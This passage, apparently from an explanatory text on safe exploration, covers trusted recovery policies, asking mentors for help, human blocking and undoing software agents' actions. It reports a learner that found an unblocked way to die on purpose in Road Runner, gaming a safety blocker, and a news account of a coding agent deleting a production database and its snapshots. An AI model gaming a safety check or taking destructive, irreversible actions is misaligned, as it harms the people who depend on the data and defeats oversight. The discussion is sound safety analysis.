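Too much caution was also a problem on Ant. When the trigger distance stayed at a quarter of its usual maximum throughout training, the robot fell only four times on average but earned a reward of 990. The robot gets 1 point for every step it stays upright, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so it had learned to do little more than stand.

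### When a trusted policy is worse than none

Daneshmand and colleagues tested three trusted policies of different quality on a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, which has two legs and falls easily. They first measured each policy's catch rate from 200 states in which an unassisted robot had just crossed the trigger distance. Left alone, 88–97% of these robots fell within about 20 steps. The team then trained learners with each trusted policy, using ten seeds and the same trigger.

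| Trusted policy | Falls in training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 | 636 |
| None (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 | 30 |

The best trusted policy cut falls by about three quarters but reduced the reward by 25%. The two weaker policies tripled the number of falls and left the learner unable to walk.

This is surprising, because a policy that catches 72% of robots that were about to fall should help each time it takes over. The likely explanation is that it had to take over repeatedly. The test counted a catch as soon as the robot was back within the trigger distance, and an untrained learner could move outside it again almost at once. With a 72% catch rate, the chance of surviving ten takeovers in a row is about 4%, compared with 74% at a catch rate of 97%. The robot with the 72% policy fell about every 67 steps, which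 left the learner little time to practise walking, so it never reached the stage at which PPO's falls become rarer.

The required catch rate for this robot and trigger is between 72% and 97%. It will be different for other systems because it depends on how often the learner needs rescuing.

Walker2D also shows what happens when the trusted policy works but the trigger fails. An earlier trigger measured distance from upright by adding height and tilt in a way that didn't suit this robot. The robot counts as fallen once its torso has dropped 0.55 m, so when it collapsed straight down, its measured distance never exceeded about 0.55. Once the permitted distance had grown beyond that, such a fall could not set off the trigger. In the runs with this trigger, 61% of falls came in episodes where the trusted policy never took over. The 97% policy did only slightly better than PPO in these runs, although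 it had passed its own test at every trigger distance.

### Counting the falls that trained the trusted policy

The trusted policies in these experiments had to learn to recover, and the robots fell during that training. Daneshmand and colleagues counted 168 falls for HalfCheetah, 17,723 for Ant and 5,469 for Go1. If all of these falls count against a single run of SafeExplorer, its advantage over PPO shrinks.

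| Robot | Fewer falls than PPO, task training only | With the trusted policy's training included |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

On Ant the total comes to about 18,600 falls, 22 times as many as CPO had with no trusted policy.

The comparison improves if several learners share one trusted policy. When 40 runs share it, the reductions are 200-fold, 29-fold and 18-fold. Designers can also train the trusted policy in a simulator or a padded rig, where falls do little damage. SafeExplorer then moves the falls to that setting, which may be all a robotics laboratory needs. This doesn't help where no simulator is accurate enough and every failure matters. All the falls in these experiments were simulated, and Daneshmand and colleagues say that real robots would still need emergency stops and human supervision.

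### Learning to undo the task

A trusted policy can also learn alongside the learner, as Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues showed in *Leave no Trace* (2017). Their robot alternates between two policies. One attempts the task, and the other, the *reset policy*, tries to return the robot and its surroundings to where they started. Each attempt gives both policies practice, and a person no longer has to set up the next attempt by hand.

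Before the robot carries out a task action, the method estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the only reset reward is 1 for success, with no discounting, this is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the reset policy takes over immediately. As the reset policy improves, the estimates rise and the task policy can explore further.

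The reset policy sometimes fails, especially early on. If it has not reached a safe starting state after N attempts, the method treats the situation as irreversible and calls for a *hard reset*, in which a person resets the robot. This judgment may be wrong, since a better policy might have found a way back.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulation on tasks that included pushing a puck without knocking it out of reach and running along the top of a cliff. On the puck task, the method needed half as many hard resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward, but it took longer. On the cliff task, it needed about a tenth as many hard resets and earned more reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

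Allowing four reset attempts instead of one on the puck task cut hard resets by a further factor of 2.5, but lowered the reward by up to 25%. More attempts save human effort but leave the robot stuck for longer when it cannot get back. These figures are medians over up to five seeds and exclude any seed that failed to learn the task, so they may slightly overstate the method's performance.

The estimates came from an ensemble, usually of 20 networks. With a single network, the robot failed to learn the puck task and still needed many hard resets. Eysenbach and colleagues compared three rules for combining the estimates. The pessimistic rule handed over control if any network's estimate was below the threshold, the realist rule if the average was, and the optimistic rule only if all of them were. In a small grid world, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently, and the other two failed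 to solve the task at high thresholds. On the robot tasks, the choice of rule made little difference.

The method can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after the robot has entered that state or a similar one. It also treats every hard reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a glass. It therefore suits tasks where a person can fix any failure afterwards. Training the reset policy until it is trustworthy is unsafe when failures are permanent.

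### RECREG's guarantee and when it begins

RECREG also trains both policies together, but its trusted policy has to avoid breaking a safety rule rather than return to the start. The rule can refer to a sequence of events. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, for example, one rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The current screen doesn't show how many steps have passed, so the state also includes a counter.

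The check approves an action if the trusted policy could take over right afterwards with a low enough probability of ever breaking the rule. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL's check can reject actions that its recovery policy could handle, because the check's estimate also depends on the current learner.

Their guarantee resembles Goodall's earlier one. If the check judges every action correctly and the risk allowances total at most ε, the whole run breaks the rule with probability at most ε. The trusted policy can be suboptimal as long as its own risk of breaking the rule is below ε from every starting state.

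How the check gets its probabilities decides when this guarantee begins. In RECREG's exact mode, designers know the probability of every transition and can compute the best trusted policy beforehand, so the guarantee holds from the first step. The model-based mode estimates these probabilities from experience. Its guarantee requires the system to have tried every action in every state a number of times that grows in proportion to

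(H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ),

where H is the number of steps within which any danger must show itself, ε′ is the permitted error in the risk estimate, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a problem with only 100 states and 5 actions, with H = 10 and both ε′ and δ at 0.01, this comes to about a billion trials of each action in each state, before multiplying by a constant. They would include the dangerous actions that the check is meant to prevent. The third mode learns the risk directly, without a model, and its guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

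Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG on small problems such as grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, with ten seeds each. It reached the required level of safety in almost all of them, and the exceptions were mainly the larger ones. However, the main results average the last 100 episodes of training, so they measure how safe the finished system is and leave out violations earlier in training. On Seaquest, a version that uses a learned world model scored higher than its competitors and rarely broke the rules, but its guarantee depends on the world model being accurate.

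Training the two policies together also makes testing harder. The trusted policy keeps changing, so a catch rate measured earlier may no longer apply. The learner's actions determine which states the trusted policy trains in, so training with a cautious learner leaves it unprepared for the states a reckless one would reach. Separate networks prevent the direct interference described earlier, but the trusted policy still depends on the shared experience. Designers who need a fixed trusted policy can pause its training at intervals, test that version, and use it until a newer one passes.

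### What the remedies can fix

A more pessimistic check reduces misses but adds unnecessary overrides, which do some harm when the trusted policy is imperfect. In the example of 100,000 proposals, suppose a stricter check halves the miss rate to 2.5% but also rejects 5% of the 98,000 recoverable actions.

| Source of failure | Original check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable actions let through | 100 | 50 |
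| Failed recoveries after necessary overrides | 19 | 19.5 |
| Failed recoveries after unnecessary overrides | 0 | 49 |
| Total | 119 | 118.5 |

The gain almost disappears. In practice, the trusted policy would probably fail less often during unnecessary overrides, because they tend to start with a larger safety margin. Even so, pessimism works best with a trusted policy that seldom fails. It also works better when the check is cautious only where it lacks data, as SEVI's uncertainty test is.

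Adding more trusted policies can widen the range of recoverable states. For example, a car that can't brake in time may still be able to swerve. But if the check approves an action whenever *any* policy seems able to recover, each added policy creates another chance of a wrong approval. Suppose none of three policies could recover from any of 2,000 proposed actions, and the check has a 5% chance of misjudging each policy. If these errors are independent, the check wrongly approves 1 − 0.95³ of the actions, or about 14%. That is about 285 actions, compared with 100 for a single policy. Designers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which policy handles which states, so that each approval depends on only one estimate.

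A second policy can also take over when the first one fails, if there is still time. In the original example, this could prevent some of the 19 failed recoveries but none of the 100 misses. A second policy gives little protection if both policies depend on the same sensor, as the F-16 accidents showed.

Screening works well against very poor trusted policies. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the catch rate from handover states before task training, which would have ruled out both harmful policies on Walker2D. But their test of 200 states is too small to certify a good policy. By the rule of three, even 200 successes out of 200 would support only a failure rate below 1.5%. Engineers have to test the trigger separately, by letting unassisted robots fail in simulation and counting how often the trigger fires in time.

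If the trusted policy fails, a person can step in either after the failure or during the recovery attempt. Leave No Trace has the person put things right afterwards, which doesn't require quick reactions but works only for damage a person can undo. Rescuing the robot during a failing recovery is much harder, because the learner and the trusted policy have already used up most of the available time.

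### Promoting the learner

A learner that has mastered a task may handle the system better than the policy that protected it. Designers could then make it the trusted policy for the next learner. If the new trusted policy can recover from more states than the old one, the next learner can explore further.

SafeExplorer's finished learners show how demanding this step is. With the trusted policy switched off, they fell in 0% of episodes on HalfCheetah, 12% on Ant and 39% on Go1. The Ant and Go1 learners are good at the task but would make poor trusted policies. The HalfCheetah result is encouraging, but that learner was in control from the start of each episode. It may have avoided falling because it seldom got into trouble, which would not show that it can recover.

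Engineers would need evidence specifically about recovery before promoting a learner to trusted policy. A delivery robot trained for speed, for example, may have learned to swerve past obstacles and carry on without ever learning to stop. Engineers should freeze the learner and test it like any other trusted policy, starting from the states in which a new learner would hand control to it.

The old trusted policy should go through the same trials as the learner. Suppose the old policy fails from 30 of 3,000 states and the learner from only 10, but the old policy could recover from eight of those 10. The learner is better on average, but replacing the old policy everywhere would introduce eight new failures. It would be safer to replace the old policy only in the kinds of state where the learner did better, and then to confirm with new trials that each policy does better in the states assigned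 to it.

States from which the old policy cannot recover are the main reason to promote the learner, but they are also the hardest to test because nothing would rescue the learner if it failed there on the real system. Engineers can test these states in a simulator, or extend the tested range in small steps while the old policy can still take over.

Errors can carry over from one generation to the next. A learner that has imitated the old policy's recoveries may share its weaknesses. If the environment model overestimates how well the brakes work, the check will also overestimate what the promoted learner can do, and trials in a simulator built on the same model will not reveal the error. A learner that earned its reward through actions the check wrongly approved may also take the system back into the resulting states during a recovery.

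Small overestimates can add up too. With its gentle trusted policy, the platform robot can safely travel at up to 4.5 m/s when it is 10 m from the edge. Suppose each promotion raises this limit by 10%, based on trials below the previous limit. After four promotions, the robot may travel at almost 6.6 m/s at that distance, but even full braking can stop it only from 6.3 m/s or less, so at the new limit it would go over the edge.

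Statistical errors also accumulate. If each promotion has a 5% chance of accepting a policy that is worse than claimed, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten promotions is about 40%, and every later generation trains under the faulty policy. Each promotion therefore needs new trials that were not used to train the learner, and measurements from the real system to check the model. Designers should also keep the original trusted policy for the states where it has proved reliable, so that a mistaken promotion affects only the newly added states.

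## Working without a reliable model

A recovery check needs a model that can predict both the result of a new action and the trusted policy's attempt to recover from it. Without such a model, the learner could find out what each action does by trying it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that a learner thorough enough to succeed in any environment will eventually destroy or incapacitate itself if the environment keeps making this possible.

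### Why trying everything ends badly

The theorem concerns *asymptotically optimal* agents. Let V(h) be the discounted future reward the agent can expect after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(h) be the most that any policy could expect from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as the history grows, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A weaker version requires only that the gap, averaged over time, goes to zero.

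Under this standard, past mistakes don't count against the agent, because the comparison starts from wherever the agent is now. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no policy could get it out. But the agent must meet the standard in *every* computable environment, including very odd ones.

Suppose the platform robot has crossed a certain ramp 20 times and gained nothing. In one computable environment, everything happens as it has so far, but the 21st crossing brings maximum reward forever. An agent that gives up after 20 crossings in the real environment would also give up in this one, because its experience would be identical. It would miss the reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after 21 crossings, or any other number, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep crossing the ramp forever. Cohen and colleagues prove this for computable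 courses of action of any length, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

The proof assumes that rewards in the real environment never approach the maximum permanently, because an agent that reached such a "heaven" could safely stop exploring.

Some things the agent must keep trying could destroy it. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7%, and this falls towards zero as the attempts continue. The agent avoids destruction only if it eventually stops meeting recognisable situations in which it could destroy itself with some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call this outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose the ability to destroy itself without losing many other abilities.

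They add that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. A perfect override puts the platform robot in a similar position. The robot can't go over the edge, so the learner can try everything else without limit. Without a model, designers may be unable to build that override.

The theorem gives no time by which the destruction must happen, so it might come long after anyone has stopped using the agent. It also does not cover agents that stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can always get a reward of 0.5 per step from one action. A second action either gives no reward until some unknown time and a reward of 1 from then on, or never gives any reward. The agent initially assigns a 50% probability to "never".

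The second action is worth trying at the start. But if it still gives no reward at step 100, the probability that it will ever give one drops to 1 in 103. One more try would then reduce the agent's expected value from 0.5 to less than 0.46, so an agent that maximises expected reward stops trying. It may therefore never get a large reward, and whether it stops before doing damage depends on its initial beliefs.

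### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can also learn about unfamiliar actions by watching the trusted policy take them. The trusted policy, called a *mentor* in this literature, may be a person or a program, and it chooses the action whenever the agent defers.

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It keeps a probability for each possible environment and each possible mentor policy, and the more it expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of deferring goes to zero. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

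An approximate version of Mentee ran on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap with a permanent reward of −30. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. On average over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

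Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it acts on its own judgement, it may generalise badly and enter a trap that the mentor has always avoided, so Cohen and colleagues do not guarantee that it is safe overall.

Cohen and Hutter address the lack of a reliable model with a pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent considers a set of plausible world models, rates each plan by its performance in the model where it does worst, and picks the plan with the best rating. A larger set makes the agent more pessimistic. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes defers to a mentor. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

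By making the agent pessimistic enough, designers can reduce the probability that it ever causes an *unprecedented* event (a kind that has never happened before) to as low a level as they like, without defining which events are bad. If no robot has ever gone over the edge of the platform, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably not be the first. The same caution stops the agent from trying harmless new things, such as a better route, until the mentor has done them. It also doesn't protect against kinds of accident that have already happened.

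The set of plausible models serves much the same purpose here as in a cautious recovery check, but the designers don't have to build the models from knowledge of the particular system. Cohen and Hutter's agent is computationally tractable only when the class of models is very simple, so they offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A less demanding rule is to ask the mentor whenever the current situation is too different from those where the mentor has already given advice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when this is enough to prevent irreparable harm. In the paper's setting, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding it throughout the run is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities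 and learns only from the mentor's answers.

They first prove that asking rarely can fail badly even with a perfect mentor. Suppose every situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is correct, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Under the assumptions of the proof, a wrong action can carry an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions during a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half its guesses are wrong, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

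If an agent's share of questions shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100%. Two assumptions together remove this obstacle.

- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. In technical terms, the family has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, or a finite *VC dimension* with situations that are not too concentrated in a few places.
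- Advice carries over to similar situations. If two situations are a distance r apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × r, where L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*.

The algorithm uses an ordinary learning method to predict the mentor's action, then looks for the nearest situation in which the mentor recommended that same action. If that situation is within a set distance r, the agent acts on the prediction. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random on a small share of steps to improve its predictions. With the distance limit, each wrong prediction adds a risk of at most L × r, so the total added risk is at most L × r times the expected number of wrong predictions. For example, if L × r is 1 in 1,000 and the expected number of wrong predictions is ten, the total added risk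 is at most 1%.

For longer runs, the designers choose a smaller r. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that over T steps the total added risk is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)) log T, where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. The number of questions is at most proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both the total added risk and the share of steps with a question therefore go to zero as T grows, but very slowly when n is large. The table leaves out all constants, so it shows how the bound on questions scales but does not predict the actual number of questions.

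| Measurements (n) | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 4 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The platform robot has two measurements, distance and speed. If a person had to answer at 10% of a million steps and took ten seconds each time, the work would take about 280 hours. A moving robot would also need a safe way to wait for each answer, as with any human oversight.

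The 2025 paper also deals with actions that permanently change what the agent can do later. In its example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't work out which is which by reasoning, but it can find out by asking a mentor once. Under similar assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, even though the agent can never start again and may never see the same state twice. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

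All these results compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor will be reckless too. The similarity assumption also replaces some of the knowledge a model would contain. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure how far the present situation is from earlier ones, and this distance must reflect danger. If the robot measures only distance and speed, it can't tell an oily floor from a dry one, and it will follow advice from the dry floor on the oily one without asking the mentor.

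*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns to detect and avoid states it cannot get out of, and calls for help if it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed less experience and fewer interventions than existing methods. Because the help comes after the mistake, the method suits tasks where someone can reverse the mistake, such as by putting back an object that a robot arm has pushed off a table.

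### Human blocking in Atari games

A person can also watch the learner constantly and block dangerous actions, so the learner doesn't need to know when to ask. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on three Atari games and trained a neural network to take over from the person.

"Trial without Error" defined a catastrophe for each of three Atari games. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalized the learner for proposing them. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then supervised the game at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

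Learners without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised learners caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues applied it to other learners, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised learner. As in the oil-patch example, training made the actions that the check wrongly approved more common.

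Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still 100 deaths per million frames. An unsupervised learner averaged 0.005 deaths per frame.

The time a person must spend watching is

time per frame × frames per catastrophic frame × catastrophic frames needed.

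In Pong, the human watching time was 0.8 s × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 is the number of frames watched per attempted catastrophe, and it was low because an untrained learner attempts catastrophes often. Once the learner has mostly learned to avoid them, that number rises to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. The Blocker therefore takes more human time to train when the learner is safer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to discover, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year, because a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from.

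The Blocker also has to stay on, because the learner still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games after mastering Pong. The probability its network gave to a catastrophic action kept changing during training, ranging between one in a billion and 30%. When Saunders and colleagues stopped the training and made the learner always choose its most probable action, the attempts stopped. They attribute the attempts to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as training continues. A Pong learner that was penalized but not blocked had the same problem and never stopped causing catastrophes.

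Human blocking relies on a person, rather than an environment model, to foresee danger. That was enough here because a player could avoid each chosen catastrophe at the last moment. A last-moment block would be too late for the platform robot. When it is 5 m from the edge and moving at 6 m/s, it can no longer brake in time, even though nothing looks wrong yet. To block the earlier acceleration, a supervisor would need to work out stopping distances, as the recovery check does with its model.

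### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

Designers can use records of a safe policy at work to decide how much of a new policy's behaviour to allow. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this without predicting the result of any action. The method uses the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action, which designers can often calculate exactly even when they know little about the environment.

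Call the safe policy π₀ and the new one π. The method caps the probability of each action a in situation x at β times its probability under the safe policy. The resulting policy is proportional to

min(π(a | x), β × π₀(a | x)).

This is the safe policy when β is very small and the new policy when β is very large. *Calibration* means using the records to choose β.

Suppose a robot delivers each parcel at slow, medium or fast speed, and the designers accept a 10% chance of dropping it. The safe policy chooses these speeds 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the new policy chooses them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. In 100 recorded deliveries under the safe policy, the robot dropped none of the 60 slow parcels, one of the 30 medium ones and two of the 10 fast ones.

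With β = 1, the capped probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum gives 20% slow, 60% medium and 20% fast. Medium and fast deliveries are now twice as common as in the records, so each gets a weight of 2, while each slow delivery gets a weight of 1/3. The three drops have a total weight of 6, and all 100 deliveries have a total weight of 100.

The method then adds an imaginary delivery that has the largest possible weight, here 2, and always ends in a drop. This allows for the unknown outcome of the next real delivery. The estimated risk is (6 + 2)/(100 + 2), or 7.8%, which is within the limit, so the search tries a larger β.

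| β | Slow | Medium | Fast | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (safe policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 4.0% | continue |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 7.8% | continue |
| 1.5 | 18% | 55% | 27% | 9.7% | continue |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 11.3% | stop, and use 1.5 |

The search starts with the safest setting and stops at the first failure, even if a larger β would pass, because picking the largest β that passes would favour policies whose risk is understated in the records. In use, the robot draws a speed from the new policy. It always accepts slow or medium, but accepts fast only 25% of the time and otherwise draws again. This produces the mix in the row for β = 1.5.

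A strict limit requires a lot of data. If the risk limit is 1 in 1,000, the imaginary failure alone means even the safe policy needs at least 999 records without harm.

The guarantee limits the average harm to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where α is the accepted risk, B is the greatest possible harm from one action, and ε is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. In the delivery example, if swapping a record changed β by 5% on average, the limit would be 14.5% instead of 10%. The theorem also assumes exact weights. When the records come from several earlier policies, these take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations.

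The average covers all the situations the robot might face and all the records it might have started with, so the risk in a particular situation can be much higher. The situations must also keep arriving in the same proportions as before, which is a serious limit for a learner whose actions determine which states it meets next.

The safe policy here supplies data and, unlike the trusted policy in a recovery check, does not have to recover from another policy's actions. It must also vary its actions. The capped policy can give an action at most β times the probability the safe policy gives it, so it can never take an action that the safe policy never takes. If the safe policy were a fixed braking rule, the capped policy could only copy it.

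Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a search for symbol sequences that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without it, the new policies soon broke the design rules in over 80% of the sequences they proposed. With an accepted risk somewhat above 60%, the search did slightly better than with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Such a high limit makes sense when a failure wastes only one test, but it would be useless for dropped parcels.

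### What designers save and what they pay

The recovery check evaluates a particular rescue from a particular state. The alternatives need less knowledge of how the system works, but they rely on something other than that evaluation.

| Method | What replaces the model | Main cost | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | A mentor, and initial beliefs that include the true environment | The mentor's time and heavy computation | Eventually performs at least as well as the mentor |
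| Pessimistic agent | A mentor and a broad class of possible models | Practical only for very simple classes, and avoids harmless novelty | Probably never causes an unprecedented event |
| Asking when unfamiliar | A mentor who answers in time, and a measure of similarity | Many questions when situations have many measurements | Added risk compared with the mentor goes to zero in longer runs |
| Human blocking | A person who sees the danger in time | Hours to years of watching | Nothing |
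| Conformal Policy Control | Varied records from a safe policy | Only gradual departures from that policy | Average harm stays near the accepted level, if situations don't change |

For a system that can cause irreversible harm, asking for help in unfamiliar situations is the most useful of these options, provided that a good mentor is available and the system can wait safely. Designers can also combine asking with a partial model. The platform robot could use the recovery check on floors where engineers have measured its braking, and stop to ask for help before driving onto any other surface. It would then need only a model of those floors and a sensor that detects when it is about to leave them.

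## Software agents whose actions may have no undo

A software agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to edit a file, run a program or use an online service. Most recent agents use a language model to choose these calls. Recovery can be easier for a software agent than for a robot, because a computer can save an exact copy of a file before the agent changes it. But the agent can also delete the copy, or send people information that they will still know after it deletes the message.

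The parts of trusted policy oversight carry over as follows.

| Part | For a software agent |
|---|---|
| State | Files, databases, accounts and permissions, plus what outsiders know |
| Failure state | For example, lost data with no copy, or a disclosed secret |
| Trusted policy | A tested restore, a compensating action such as a refund, or a stop followed by a hand-over to a person |
| Resting set | Data intact, no operation half finished, and the agent idle |
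| Environment model | Knowledge of what each tool call changes |

Stopping is safe only between operations, as the half-finished money transfer showed, and only if someone is available to take over.

### Restoring, compensating, or neither

Designers can sort actions by how fully recovery could undo them. A saved copy can restore an edited private file exactly. A refund only compensates for a mistaken charge, because the customer went without the money for a while and may have paid an overdraft fee. Nothing can take back a password that the agent has sent to a stranger.

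*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an action as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent can write that state back without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change.

In a draft classification of 536 tools that agents can use, 333 have no effect on anything outside the agent. Of the other 203, 15% are labelled restorable, 9% compensable, 19% hard to recover from and 57% irreversible. These labels may be optimistic. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools with AI assistance, including all 31 labelled restorable in the draft, and gave that label to only two. Sufi's label differed from the draft in 73 cases, and in 67 of them Sufi rated the tool harder to undo.

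The same tool can also belong in different classes depending on the circumstances. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich editor.

The recovery check cannot rely on a tool's own description alone for this information. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but not whether a later action can compensate for its effects. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes for 481 tools, and the results differed from their labels for 118. For 20 tools, the marks would have let the agent act without approval, although the labels required it.

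### A database with an hourly snapshot

Suppose an agent works on a shop's order database, which other people change 20 times a minute. The system saves a snapshot every hour, and the trusted policy recovers by restoring the latest good one. At 10:40 the agent recalculates every price and gets them wrong. If somebody notices at 10:50, restoring the 10:00 snapshot removes the error along with 50 minutes of other people's work, or 1,000 changes. If nobody notices until 11:20, the 11:00 snapshot already contains the error, so the trusted policy has to restore the 10:00 one, and other people lose 1,600 changes.

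The recovery check therefore needs a limit on how much work a restore may lose. Suppose the designers accept a loss of 300 changes, or 15 minutes of work, and expect somebody to notice any error within 10 minutes. The agent may then alter the whole table only in the first five minutes after a snapshot. After that, it has to take a new snapshot first, which limits the loss to 200 changes.

| Action proposed at 10:40 | Recovery available | Result |
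|---|---|---|
| Count yesterday's orders | None needed | allow |
| Correct 50 internal notes, after saving the old text | Write the old text back | allow |
| Recalculate every price | Restore the 10:00 snapshot | take a new snapshot first |
| Charge 50 customers | Refund them | allow within an agreed budget, or ask a person |
| Email 50 customers | None | ask a person |
| Delete the database and its snapshots | None | refuse |

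The check must also consider effects outside the database. If the agent corrected 50 delivery addresses instead of 50 notes, saving the old addresses would make the change recoverable only until the courier collected the parcels.

Saving only the rows the agent changes avoids most of the lost work. Waghmare and Sufi tested an undo that restores a row's old value only if nobody has changed that row since. The undo still worked after someone had edited a different row. If someone had edited the same row, it left the newer value in place, and a person then has to decide what that row should contain.

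They found the same problem with files. Restoring a whole saved file erased later work in all eight tests in which someone else had edited the file after the agent. A merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the four where the edits overlapped, the merge changed nothing. The tests were small and artificial, and nobody wrote to a file during the undo.

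Comparing the restored data with the original does not reveal this kind of loss. In another test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but destroyed the other person's row.

The procedure for restoring a snapshot counts as a trusted policy only after someone has rehearsed it. Until then, nobody knows whether the snapshot's data is complete, whether the agent's account has permission to restore it, or how long the shop will be closed. If rehearsals resemble real emergencies, then by the rule of three a year of successful weekly rehearsals supports a failure rate below about 6%, and a year of successful daily ones supports a rate below about 0.8%.

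The agent must also be unable to destroy the snapshots. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the developer Alexey Grigorev let Anthropic's coding agent manage the servers behind two websites. The agent deleted both sites' infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups.

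Amazon's support staff helped restore the data, which took about a day. Neither Grigorev nor the agent could have restored it without them, so a recovery check should have rejected the deletion. Grigorev has since added regular restore tests and protection against deletion, and he now carries out destructive operations himself.

### Preparing the undo before the action

Some actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore builds its tools in three parts. The first runs just before the action and saves what is needed to undo it, such as a copy of a database that the agent is about to delete. The second performs the action, and the third can reverse it at any time until the agent's work becomes final. Tools that send external mail or make payments have no third part, so CoAgent holds them back until every agent ahead in the queue has finished and can no longer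 force an undo.

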